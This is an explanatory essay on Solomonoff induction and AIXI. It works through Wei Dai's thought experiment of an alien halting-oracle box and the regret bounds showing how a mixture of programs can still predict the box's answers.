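# How Solomonoff induction predicts a world containing a black box it cannot model

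## What are Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the black box problem?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published it in 1964 as an answer to the old philosophical question of how past observations should guide expectations about what comes next. His method considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Most scientific theories amount to rules that a computer could follow, so the method seems to leave very little out. The black box problem concerns an apparent exception, a device whose behaviour no program can reproduce.

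The problem comes from a story that Wei Dai posted in July 2005 to a mailing list he ran on theories in which every possible universe exists. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and announces that some of the laws of physics are not computable. The aliens sell sealed boxes that exploit those laws. They claim that each box is a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given computer program ever stops. A box takes one question an hour. Earth gets one free sample and can buy more at a reasonable price, but nobody may look inside. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, and people get ready to spend their savings on boxes. Then the artificial intelligence in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It assigns zero probability to the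 existence of a halting oracle, so it concludes that the sample's perfect record must be luck.

The AI's rule for weighing hypotheses came from the same mailing list. Three days earlier Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, had proposed measuring how real a pattern is by the fraction of all possible programs that output it, which is Solomonoff's idea put to work as a theory of what exists. (The second half of Finney's proposal, about which observer one should expect to be, plays no part here.)

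The people of Earth can check only some of the box's answers by running programs. When the box answers "it stops", a tester can run the program and wait. When the box answers "it never stops", no amount of waiting confirms the answer, and only a mathematical proof will do. Hal Finney, in reply to Dai, worried that passing the tests might show only that the aliens had better algorithms or far more computing power than humanity. Dai suggested building hard problems backwards from solutions the testers already knew. That would catch a clumsy fake, but any record of tests is finite, and a good enough fake could match it. Whether people could reasonably believe the aliens anyway is a separate dispute from whether any evidence could lead the predictor to believe in the box.

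### What no program can do

A function is computable if a single program gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. Alan Turing made this idea exact in 1936 with an imaginary machine that has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes symbols, and a finite table of rules. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that such a machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so one could put all programs in a numbered list. No numbered list can hold every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so nearly all such sequences have no program that produces them.

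The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, on a given input, ever stops. Individual cases can be very hard. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with only 25 internal states that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

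No program can solve the halting problem in general. Suppose a program H could take any program p and any input x and always determine correctly whether p stops on x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, D loops forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

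The theorem does not rule out correct answers for a finite list of programs. For any such list, there is a program with all the right answers written into it, even if nobody knows which program it is. The proof also applies only to programs, not to devices in general. Finney pointed out that it assumes that only a finite amount of computation can happen in a finite time. If the aliens' physics broke that assumption, their box would not contradict any mathematics.

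### Busy beavers and omega

Two families of numbers show how much a halting oracle could compute. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state Turing machine takes when started on a blank tape. (A variant counts the symbols the machine leaves on the tape.) A program that computed BB(n) would solve the halting problem, since any n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. A computable function that stayed above BB(n) would also solve it, so no such function exists. BB(n) therefore grows faster than any computable function, as Computational Complexity's *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) states.

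The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, which Blanchard and colleagues established with a computer-checked proof after decades of attempts. The sixth is at least a tower of exponents (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is another tower of 65,536 twos. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the much smaller lower bound known in 2022 had more digits than there are atoms in the universe. Finding the exact value would require first solving a problem similar to the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by people who search for these numbers.

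With the aliens' box, we could have found BB(5) in a weekend. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, and we first need to know how many of them eventually stop. For any number k, we could write a program that runs all the machines in parallel and stops once k of them have stopped, then ask the box whether that program ever stops. If we choose k at the middle of the remaining range each time, each answer halves the range, so 44 questions are enough to find the exact number. We then run the machines until that many have stopped. BB(5) is the number of steps taken by the last one to stop, and the machines still running will never stop.

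Chaitin's omega does the same with a single number, the probability that a universal machine stops when coin tosses supply its program. Each program of L bits that stops contributes 2^−L to the total. If you knew the first S binary digits of omega, you could run all programs side by side, adding up the contributions of those that stop, until the sum reached the number those digits give. Any program of S bits or fewer that was still running would then run forever, because its contribution would push the sum past omega. So S digits are enough to determine which of the roughly 2^S programs up to S bits long stop. The digits are also incompressible. The shortest program that prints the first S of them is roughly S bits long, and no pattern in the early digits helps predict the later ones.

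### The Solomonoff prior

Feed a universal machine random bits, one coin toss at a time, and watch what it prints. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print x and perhaps more, leaving out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. A program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. To predict, divide: the probability that the next symbol is 1, given x so far, is M(x1)/M(x).

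Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M can also be written, up to a constant factor, as a weighted sum of all the probability assignments that a program can approximate from below. Each assignment has a positive weight that gets smaller as its shortest description gets longer. In this form M is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, and each assignment is a hypothesis. After each observation, each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

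A mixture of four hypotheses is enough to show how Solomonoff induction works. The first always predicts 1, the second alternates between 1 and 0, the third repeats 110, and the fourth treats each bit as a fair coin toss. Their starting weights are one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth, and the observations are 110110.

| Hypothesis | Start | After 1 | After 11 | After 110 | After 110110 |
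|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 50% | 53.3% | 76.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1, 0 by turns | 25% | 26.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 110 repeated | 12.5% | 13.3% | 19.0% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Fair coin | 12.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| *Mixture's probability that 1 comes next* | 93.8% | 70.0% | 78.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |

If a hypothesis ruled out what happened, its weight drops to zero and stays there. The coin hypothesis never rules anything out, so it always keeps some weight, but that weight shrinks relative to the weight of any hypothesis that predicts better than chance.

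Log loss is the usual way to score predictions. A predictor that gave probability q to the symbol that came up loses −log₂ q bits. It loses nothing if that probability was 100 per cent, one bit if it was 50 per cent, and an infinite amount if it was zero. Its total loss is the sum over all the symbols. Over the six symbols above, the coin loses 6 bits, the third hypothesis loses none and the first loses an infinite amount. The mixture loses just under 3 bits, most of it on the first 0, to which it had given a probability of 21 per cent.

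The probabilities M gives to the next symbol can add up to less than one, which the toy example doesn't show. This happens because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose we replace the coin with a program that prints 11 and then nothing more, and keep the weight at one eighth. After 11, the mixture gives a probability of two thirds to a 1 and one sixth to a 0, and the remaining sixth goes to no symbol. M is therefore a semimeasure, an assignment whose probabilities may fall short of one in this way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that M gives positive probability to the string simply ending. Normalised M rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In the example they become four fifths and one fifth, and their ratio stays the same. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability means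 anything. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), he treats it as mainly a formal side effect of using a class of hypotheses wide enough to contain its own mixture.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, extends the scheme from predicting to acting. It weighs the programs that could be generating its observations and rewards in response to its actions, much as M weighs the programs that could be generating a sequence. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Dai's fraud-prevention AI has to approve or forbid a sale, so it is closer to AIXI than to a pure predictor.

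Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is computable. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding the contribution of each one that prints x. But we can never be sure the total is final, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x. The predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such numbers and its estimate can rise or fall. Sterkenburg gives an argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, that no cleverer method can avoid the problem. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Normalised M learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability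 of AIXI* that even an endless series of improving estimates may never settle on its choices.

Rathmanner and Hutter still defend M as a gold standard, in the way that a complete search of every possible game is the standard for chess even though no one can carry it out. Running M would require a halting oracle like the aliens' box, which M itself seems unable to model. With such an oracle, one could calculate M's predictions to any desired accuracy.

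### Why the box seems to get probability zero

Suppose the box is asked whether each program halts, in a fixed order that a program can generate. The mixture M gives zero weight to the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle, which would answer correctly for every program. Every hypothesis in M is a program, and a program that predicted all the oracle's answers would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This also rules out probabilistic programs, because the right answers could be computed from any program that gave them probability one. Updating multiplies weights, so the oracle hypothesis stays at zero however long the box answers correctly.

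Rathmanner and Hutter write that adding every uncomputable environment to the mixture would change nothing, since the universal prior assigns each of them zero probability. They consider this convenient. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, considered it dangerous, because an AI built this way would be "forever stuck" with the idea that uncomputable phenomena cannot exist. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, concluded that nobody should base a theory of reality on such a prior without being absolutely certain that halting oracles are impossible.

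Moshe Looks, a reader of Dai's story, suggested that the AI could instead believe in a box that works only for programs up to some enormous size S. A program for such a box exists because the set of answers is finite. But the program has to contain about S bits of omega, so Dai replied that its weight would be around 2^−S. Even after the box had worked for every program up to size S, the AI would put the chance that it also worked up to size S + 100 at about 2^−100. Dai thought a person in the same position would grow confident that the box would keep working.

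Using a more powerful kind of program does not easily solve the problem either. If the mixture were built from machines with a halting oracle inside them, the aliens' box would be an ordinary hypothesis. But the proof about H and D applies to those machines too. They cannot solve their own halting problem, and the new mixture would give zero probability to a box that could. Dai's point was that this only moves the gap up a level, because the aliens might have such a box.

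The zero probability applies to a claim about an endless series of answers, though, and nobody ever observes an endless series. Every finite record of the box's answers has a positive probability under M, since some program prints exactly that record. Each hour, then, the predictor still gives some probability to "stops" and some to "never stops", whatever probability it gives the aliens' story. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, based his reply to Dai (2009) on those hourly predictions. He argued that M is meant to predict the universe at least as well as any computable method does, without assuming that the universe is computable.

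## Why might a mixture of programs cope with an uncomputable box?

Yudkowsky's argument began as an answer to a different puzzle. On 28 May 2009 Dai wrote to a mailing list on logic that no probability distribution could be truly universal. For any distribution P over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which P gives a probability below some tiny threshold. (The original threshold was one divided by 3^^^3, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.) That description of the number is only one sentence long, so a prior that favours simple things ought to give the number a decent probability, but P does not.

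Yudkowsky replied the same day with his more modest standard, that M only has to predict about as well as computable methods do. If a computer could do your reasoning about the universe, then M already includes that reasoning, even when the things you are reasoning about are uncomputable. The puzzling number is not a problem by this standard. When P is M itself, no short program can find the number, because if one could, M would have given the number a much higher probability.

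Dai accepted a good deal of this the next day. He agreed that a computable person could not beat M in a prediction game, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics would not seem to give the person any advantage. (He was less sure about people who had an uncomputable device to think with.)

The exchange resumed in 2010 with a post called *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, in which Dai asked why human beings are any good at philosophy. He gave an agent like AIXI as an example of a mind that would not be, because it could never realise that its prior was wrong. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that AIXI would predict the black box, and the rest of the world from the box's answers, as well as any person could, since that person's way of predicting was already in the mixture. He suggested thinking of AIXI as containing all computable ways of predicting the universe, rather than all computable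 models of it, as most people do. Another reader pointed out that the mixture must also contain a great many bad ways of predicting. The claim therefore needs a theorem that holds however many bad predictors the mixture contains.

### The proof

Let q be any computable predictor, and let q(x) be the probability it gives to a whole string x. This is the product of the probabilities q gave to each symbol as it came up. If those were 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2, then q(x) is 3/16.

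M is a weighted sum of many probability assignments, and q is one of them. Call its weight w. Then

M(x) = w·q(x) + (the weighted probabilities from everything else in the mixture).

Nothing in the brackets can be negative, because probabilities and weights never are. If we throw the brackets away, what remains cannot be larger than M(x), so

M(x) ≥ w·q(x).

This property is dominance. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the inequality around:

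−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + log₂(1/w).

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss over a string's symbols equals minus the logarithm of the whole string's probability. In the small example, the three losses of 1, 0.415 and 1 bits add up to 2.415, which is −log₂(3/16). The last inequality therefore means that M's total log loss exceeds q's by at most log₂(1/w) bits.

Sterkenburg states the result as a constant limit on M's regret relative to every computable predictor, on every finite sequence. Yudkowsky had sketched the proof later in Dai's thread, on 11 June 2009, and remarked that it seemed fairly trivial once one scored predictions by their accumulated logarithms. The limit still holds if M is normalised, because normalising never lowers the probability M gives to the symbol that comes up.

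The weight w depends on program length. If it takes L bits of code to make the universal machine imitate q, then w is at least 2^−L, so M's total log loss is at most L bits more than q's.

The proof assumes nothing about where x came from, so x could be the output of a computer, a radioactive source, a halting oracle, or an enemy who knows exactly how M works. The limit holds at every point along every sequence, not only on average or with some sequences excluded.

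### What a limit of 100 bits is worth

Suppose someone studies the aliens' box and finds a 100-bit program that predicts its answers. Each time, the program gives a probability of 66 per cent to the answer that comes up, so it loses 0.6 bits per answer. (The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether anyone could find such a program for a real oracle.) Suppose also that the fair coin, which loses one bit per answer, takes 10 bits to write down. Dominance applies to both, so each sets an upper limit on M's total loss.

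| Answers so far | Loss of the 100-bit rule | Limit on M's loss from the rule | Limit on M's loss from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 160 | 110 |
| 225 | 135 | 235 | 235 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 700 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 10,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 600,100 | 1,000,010 |

At first the coin's limit is lower, so a good rule guarantees nothing extra. The two limits cross after 225 answers, or a little over nine days at one answer an hour. After that M must do better than a coin, and its average loss over a million answers is at most 0.6001 bits.

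The 100 bits are an upper bound, and M may lose far fewer, because other predictors in the mixture may do nearly as well as the rule with shorter programs, or better with longer ones. The theorem also doesn't determine when M loses the bits. It could lose them gradually over the first few hundred answers, or lose a large part of them on one answer to which it had assigned a probability near zero.

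A program that captured how a whole person reasons would be far longer than one for this rule. If it took a billion bits, M could fall a billion bits behind, and at one answer an hour the coin's limit would stay lower for more than 100,000 years. By itself, then, the theorem guarantees little about a person and a box over a human lifetime.

But M would have observed other things before the box, and earlier observations can greatly reduce later errors. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an example in which every observation is the same digital picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The limit for the whole sequence allows M about a million errors. Once M has seen the picture, though, a very short program can copy it, and Hutter proves a second limit that allows only a handful of further errors. He derived that limit for computable sources,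 but a similar reduction should apply to an M that had observed people for years before the aliens arrived, because it would already have learned much about how people reason.

### The assumption that the convergence theorem needs

People usually quote a different theorem in favour of Solomonoff induction, one that assumes a computable probability distribution μ generates the observations. As Hutter sets out, M's predictions then converge to μ's with probability one, so M ends up giving roughly the true chances.

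When the source involves no chance, μ gives probability 1 to every beginning of the one sequence it produces, so by dominance M gives each beginning a probability of at least w. M's probability can only fall as the beginning gets longer, and it cannot fall below w, so it levels off at some positive value. M's probability for the correct next symbol is the ratio of one such probability to the one before it, so it approaches 1. If the sequence has a 100-bit program, the amounts by which these predictions fall short of 1 add up to at most 69 (100 times the natural logarithm of 2), even if the sequence never ends.

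This proof also relies on dominance, but here the mixture must dominate the true source, so the true source must have a positive weight in the mixture. If no program could generate the box's answers, the true source has a weight of zero and the proof does not apply. The limit on regret requires a positive weight only for the rival predictor, and any rival that a person could write as a program has one.

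Hutter thought that uncomputable sources could safely be ignored, but he offered an example to reassure readers who felt uneasy about this. It is a bent coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number, say Chaitin's omega. No program gives the coin's exact chances, so the convergence theorem does not cover it. Yet a simple rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace predicts the coin well. After h heads in n tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). On average, it loses only about ½ log₂ n bits more than someone who knew omega exactly, or roughly ten bits over a million tosses. M loses at most a fixed number of bits more than Laplace's rule, so it also learns to predict the coin, even though it gives no weight to the coin's true description. The same holds for any source, computable or not, if some computable predictor's average extra loss per symbol on it shrinks to zero.

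At the other extreme is a sequence built to defeat M, such as the one Dai proposed in June 2009. At each step, a being with an uncomputable device works out M's prediction and outputs the symbol to which M gives the lower probability. M therefore gives the actual symbol a probability of at most one half and loses at least one bit, while the fair coin loses exactly one. But M can never be more than about 10 bits behind the coin, so its losses above one bit a symbol total no more than about 10 bits over the endless sequence. These excess losses must shrink towards zero, and M's probabilities must approach 50 per cent, as Yudkowsky expected in his reply. The attack therefore fails by log loss, although M still gives the wrong symbol a slightly higher probability at every step, which can matter to someone who has to bet.

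Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable if it converges to the truth, and optimal if it does about as well as any of its rivals. He compares optimality to an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody could prove induction will always work and tried instead to prove that it works if any method does. Reichenbach's argument relied on the rule of expecting the frequencies seen so far to continue, and Sterkenburg judges it unconvincing in the end. The theorem about log loss is a stronger argument because it covers every computable rival and gives a numerical limit on how far behind M can be.

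Even so, it falls a little short of Reichenbach's hope, because some computable predictor may become more and more certain of the right symbols on a sequence where M does not. The theorem limits only the running total, so M could do slightly better than that predictor on many symbols, lose the whole advantage on a single bad prediction, and do the same again later. Sterkenburg notes that two versions of M, built from different universal machines, need not converge to each other on every sequence.

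### How infallible programs add up to a fallible predictor

The proof treated M as a mixture of predictors. M can also be defined as the sum over all programs that print the observations, and this definition seems to exclude most predictors. A program drops out permanently once it prints one wrong symbol, and people often make wrong predictions. M therefore seems to include only predictors that have never been wrong and that reproduce all the noise in the data.

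The forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* defends Yudkowsky's claim and recommends a text by Legg, an AI researcher. In the comments, the post's writer said that the tricky part of the proof is showing that two definitions of Solomonoff induction are equivalent. One definition uses programs that never make mistakes, and the other uses probability assignments that may make many. The rest of the proof is easy once this equivalence is established.

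A sum over programs amounts to a mixture of predictors because the programs can contain random bits. For example, a predictor might have code L bits long and always give the symbol 1 a probability of 75 per cent. We can turn it into a machine that prints symbols by adding two coin tosses per symbol after the code. The machine prints 0 if both tosses are tails and 1 otherwise. Three symbols take six tosses, which can fall in 64 ways, each giving a different program. Each 1 can come from three pairs of tosses and the 0 from only one, so 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 of the 64 programs print 110.

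Each of these nine is a separate program of L + 6 bits, and each prints 110 without a mistake. Together they contribute

9 × 2^−(L+6) = 2^−L × 9/64

to M(110). The fraction 9/64 is also 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, which is the probability that the predictor gave to 110. The nine infallible programs therefore add up to one fallible predictor with a weight of 2^−L. When the 0 arrived, it eliminated three quarters of the programs that had printed 11, so the predictor's share of the total fell to a quarter of what it had been (before rescaling). Bayesian updating multiplies the weight by the same quarter. The predictor paid for its poor guess and stayed in the mixture.

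The method also works for a predictor whose probabilities change from symbol to symbol. The machine reads the coin tosses as the binary digits of a number y between 0 and 1. It divides this interval into two parts, in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, and prints the symbol whose part contains y. It then divides that part in the same way for the following symbol, and so on. When y is random, the machine prints x with probability exactly q(x).

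Some members of the mixture are harder to convert, because a program can only approximate their probabilities from below. A commenter on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* described how to make a single choice in this case. A marker starts at 0. Whenever the approximation adds probability to one of the possible symbols, the marker moves forward by that amount, and the machine prints that symbol if the marker passes y. If the probabilities add up to less than one, the marker may never reach y and the machine prints nothing, which accounts for the missing probability of a semimeasure.

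Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the sum over programs and the mixture over semimeasures define the same set of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. On the universal machines the paper considers, every program that prints anything has a header, which picks out a particular machine, and a remainder, which is that machine's input. Programs that share a header contribute a total of 2^−(length of header) times the probability that their machine prints x when its input is random. Together, these machines produce every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, so the whole sum is a mixture in which each of those semimeasures has a positive weight. Conversely, any such mixture is the M of some universal machine, provided that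 a program can approximate its weights from below.

Most members of the mixture are not computable predictors. No program can list only the computable ones, because it would have to solve the halting problem to determine which candidate programs always give an answer. Hutter explains that Leonid Levin avoided this problem by widening the class to everything that a program can approximate from below, which a program can list. The proof still holds with the extra members because it uses only q's term. It does not require a mixture either. Wood and colleagues construct a prior that dominates every computable predictor without being a mixture of this kind, and the limit on regret also applies to it.

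Noise in the data is no obstacle either. Suppose a camera has 1,000 pixels that show random black or white whatever is in front of it. A program that prints the picture exactly will almost always need about 1,000 bits for those pixels. This reduces its weight by a factor of about 2^1000, but it does the same to competing programs, whatever they predict for the rest of the picture, so their relative weights stay about the same. Among the programs that have matched the noise so far, about half the weight is on those that predict black for the next random pixel and half on those that predict white. M therefore gives each colour a probability close to 50 per cent, as it should.

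### Models of the world and ways of predicting it

The mixture form of M suggests treating each program as a method that somebody might use to make predictions. M then need not be helpless when the real universe is missing from its list, as it would seem to be if each program were a possible universe. Readers who took up Yudkowsky's argument later described the programs as maps that a reasoner might draw, which can be useful even if the territory is not computable.

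M's probabilities are the same in both pictures. The second picture leaves out nothing from the first, because any model of a universe can be run to predict what happens next. It also makes it easier to see why an entry can be valuable even if it is a false or incomplete description. Laplace's rule, for example, keeps a tally of heads and tails and contains no information about omega. It is a very poor account of what the bent coin is, but its presence in the mixture guarantees that M will predict the coin well.

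The two pictures also require different assumptions about computability. To be confident that the true universe is on the list, you have to believe that nature never does anything uncomputable. Sterkenburg calls this a physical Church–Turing thesis and considers it hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature does not seem to be subject to the computability limits that statisticians face. You need only the original Church–Turing thesis, which is about the procedures people can follow, to be confident that M will predict about as well as we can. If that thesis holds, M gives positive weight to any forecasting method you could write down as a fixed procedure.

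The aliens' box would refute the physical thesis but not the original one, because its owners still couldn't work out its answers with pencil and paper. One of them might be a forecaster who is convinced that the box is a halting oracle. If she is computable, some program makes the same forecasts as she does, including those she makes only because she trusts the box. Like her, the program can do this without solving the halting problem, by reading the box's past answers and turning them into probabilities. M therefore gives this program a weight above zero, even though it gives zero weight to the hypothesis that the box is an oracle.

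## How well can it predict the box's own answers?

M can predict a halting oracle's answers about short programs almost perfectly, but it predicts the output of a box that prints the digits of Chaitin's omega no better than chance. Online discussions of the black box often treat the two devices as one example because either would let its owner solve the halting problem. However, the oracle spreads the same information over far more answers. Twenty digits of omega determine about two million halting answers, so most of those answers add almost no new information.

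### Questions about short programs

Suppose the box accepts only programs of at most 20 bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2,097,151 of them, and someone asks about each one once, from shortest to longest. A plain table of the answers would take one bit per program.

A far shorter program can produce the same table by the method that found BB(5). It stores one number, the count of these programs that eventually stop, and runs them all until that many have stopped.

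The count lies between 0 and 2,097,151, so it takes 21 bits. Stating the limit of 20 takes about 9 more. The code for running and counting programs has a fixed length, whatever the limit. For programs of at most L bits, the total is therefore about

L + 2 log₂ L + a constant,

and by dominance M's total log loss on the answers can't exceed this. If the code took 500 bits, M would lose at most about 530 bits on all 2,097,151 answers, while a fair coin would lose 2,097,151. At one answer an hour, the questions would take 239 years, and M's limit would drop below the coin's after about three weeks.

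M isn't given the count, but it contains a version of the program for every possible count, and the box's answers eliminate the wrong versions.

With a limit of 2 bits, for example, there are seven programs, A to G, and eight possible counts. Suppose four of the programs stop, in the order C, A, F, D. A version with a count of 5, 6 or 7 waits forever for another program to stop and never predicts anything. A version with a count of 2 stops waiting after C and A, and wrongly predicts that F and D never stop. The table shows how a normalised mixture of these versions, with equal starting weights, would predict the answers.

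| Question | Box's answer | Counts not yet eliminated | Probability given to the answer | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stops | 0 to 4 | 60% | 0.74 |
| B | never stops | 2 to 4 | 100% | 0 |
| C | stops | 2 to 4 | 100% | 0 |
| D | stops | 2 to 4 | 33.3% | 1.58 |
| E | never stops | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| F | stops | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| G | never stops | 4 | 100% | 0 |

The mixture loses 2.3 bits in total. Without normalisation it would lose exactly 3, because of the versions that never predict anything. It loses bits only when the box answers "stops" for a program that runs longer than any already known to stop. That answer also makes the box's answer predictable for every program that stops sooner, so the mixture loses no bits on F after D.

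The same thing happens on a larger scale. If a million of the 2,097,151 programs stop and the questions come in random order, this mixture loses about 20 bits in total. On average, it loses bits on only about 14 of the answers.

Instead of the count, the program could use the first 20 digits of omega, as *The Halting Probability Omega* points out. It could also use the running time of the slowest program that stops, which is sometimes shorter to write down. For five-state Turing machines, that running time takes 26 bits, while the count takes 44. For six-state machines, the count takes only 56 bits, but the running time is too large for anyone to write out in binary.

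Barzdin's lemma confirms the calculation. It concerns sets whose members a program can list one by one, such as the set of programs that stop. As *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* states it, a program that is given n needs at most log₂ n bits, plus a constant, to reproduce the first n yes-or-no answers about membership. Here n is about 2^21, so the lemma gives the same 21 bits. The lemma also establishes that some sets need at least log₂ n bits, so no shorter description could replace the count in general. A program that isn't given n may need up to about 2 log₂ n bits, but the extra bits only specify where to stop printing. M doesn't need them because it also includes programs that print more than the observations so far.

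If the questions follow a fixed order that a program can generate, a box with a length limit is a computable source, so M includes a hypothesis that describes it exactly.

### Who chooses the questions?

M predicts everything it observes, including the questions, and the theorem limits only its total loss. This doesn't matter when a short program can generate the questions, as when they are asked in order from shortest to longest. Otherwise, M might predict the questions unusually well and lose a lot on the answers while keeping its total loss within the limit.

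Choosing the questions at random makes the box's answers little harder to predict. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) describes a sequence that alternates random digits with the digits of π. M's probabilities approach 10 per cent for each possible random digit and 100 per cent for the correct digit of π. A sequence that alternates coin tosses that pick a program with the box's answers has the same structure. The chance that M beats a fair coin by k bits or more on the tosses is at most 2^−k, so its loss on the answers is unlikely to exceed the earlier limit by more than a few bits. If a person picks the questions in a way that a program could imitate, the limit increases by the length of that program.

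We could cover questions from any source by building the mixture from programs that receive each question as input and predict only the answer. AIXI treats its own actions this way. The proof of dominance then applies to the answers alone, and the limit holds even if an enemy chooses the questions.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether M itself can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. In their simplest example, every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything. Normalised M learns to predict the even bits, and they proved a similar result for any computable rule that always either predicts the next symbol correctly or makes no prediction. The probability that normalised M gives to the symbols the rule predicts approaches 1, whatever the other symbols are.

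A box with a length limit follows such a rule, because a finite table is computable. But the theorem doesn't determine how quickly normalised M learns the table. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether normalised M's total error has a limit that depends on the length of the rule. Without normalisation, M can fail even on the copied bits. For some choices of the odd bits, its probability for the even bits doesn't converge to 1, because it keeps giving some probability to the sequence ending.

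### Longer programs

Without a length limit, no single program can produce all the answers. But for any limit we choose, M contains a program with the right count, and each bit added to the limit makes that program only about one bit longer.

| Longest program asked about | Questions | Time at one an hour | Bits for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2,047 | 85 days | 11 |
| 20 bits | 2,097,151 | 239 years | 21 |
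| 30 bits | 2,147,483,647 | 245,000 years | 31 |
| 40 bits | 2.2 trillion | 251 million years | 41 |

Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of questions but adds only about one bit to the limit on M's total loss. M will keep losing bits on programs that run for longer than it predicted. Each such loss happens only once, because the answer eliminates every version whose time limit was too short. Over n answers, from the shortest program upwards, M loses at most about log₂ n bits plus smaller terms, so its average loss per answer shrinks to zero.

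Dai, replying to Moshe Looks, put the chance that the box would keep working for programs up to 100 bits longer at about 2^−100. That figure is about right as the probability of one exact list of answers. But if the box has so far worked for all programs up to 20 bits, the list contains about 2.7 × 10^36 further answers, and a loss of 100 bits spread over that many is negligible. Someone who is sure that the box will keep working still doesn't know which answers it will give, so she can't use that confidence to assign the exact list a high probability.

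M can even do far better than every computable predictor. The program with the right count may have to run longer than any computable time limit, but its weight in M doesn't depend on its running time. According to a second part of Barzdin's lemma, quoted in *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008), there is at least one set that a program can list for which every description of the first n answers that a machine could decode within a given computable time is at least some fixed fraction of n bits long.

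A computable predictor with a low total loss would provide a short description of this kind. Every computable predictor therefore loses a number of bits proportional to n on that set, while M loses only about log₂ n. M does better here than Yudkowsky's standard requires, which is that it should do about as well as any computable method. M has this advantage because it isn't computable, and we would need a halting oracle to use this advantage.

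A rule could also predict only the "stops" answers, by running each program as the human testers did. Lattimore and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover this rule, which never finishes when a program runs forever, and they suspect that the theorem fails for such rules in general. But they show that normalised M would learn to predict a simpler box, which receives only programs that print something and reports the first bit each one prints.

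### A box that prints omega

The counting trick doesn't work for omega, even though a program can approximate omega from below. As the approximation runs, each program's status can change only once, from "still running" to "stopped", but the digits of the rising total can change back and forth. For example, when the total goes from 0.0111 to 0.1000 in binary, all four digits after the point change.

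Omega's incompressibility rules out other shortcuts too. According to *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, a program given n still needs at least n − log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, up to a constant, to print the first n digits. For a million digits, the minimum is about 29 bits less than a million, again up to a constant.

A good predictor of the box's digits could be used to write a program that prints them and is shorter than the digits themselves. The interval method that turns coin tosses into a predictor's symbols also works in reverse. If a computable predictor gives the first 1,000 digits a total probability of 2^−900, those digits correspond to an interval of that width, and about 900 bits are enough to pick out a number inside it. Those bits and the predictor's code would then be enough to print the digits. Since the digits can't be compressed much,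 the predictor's code would have to contain most of the missing 100 bits. It could have the first 100 digits written into it, but it would have to guess the rest.

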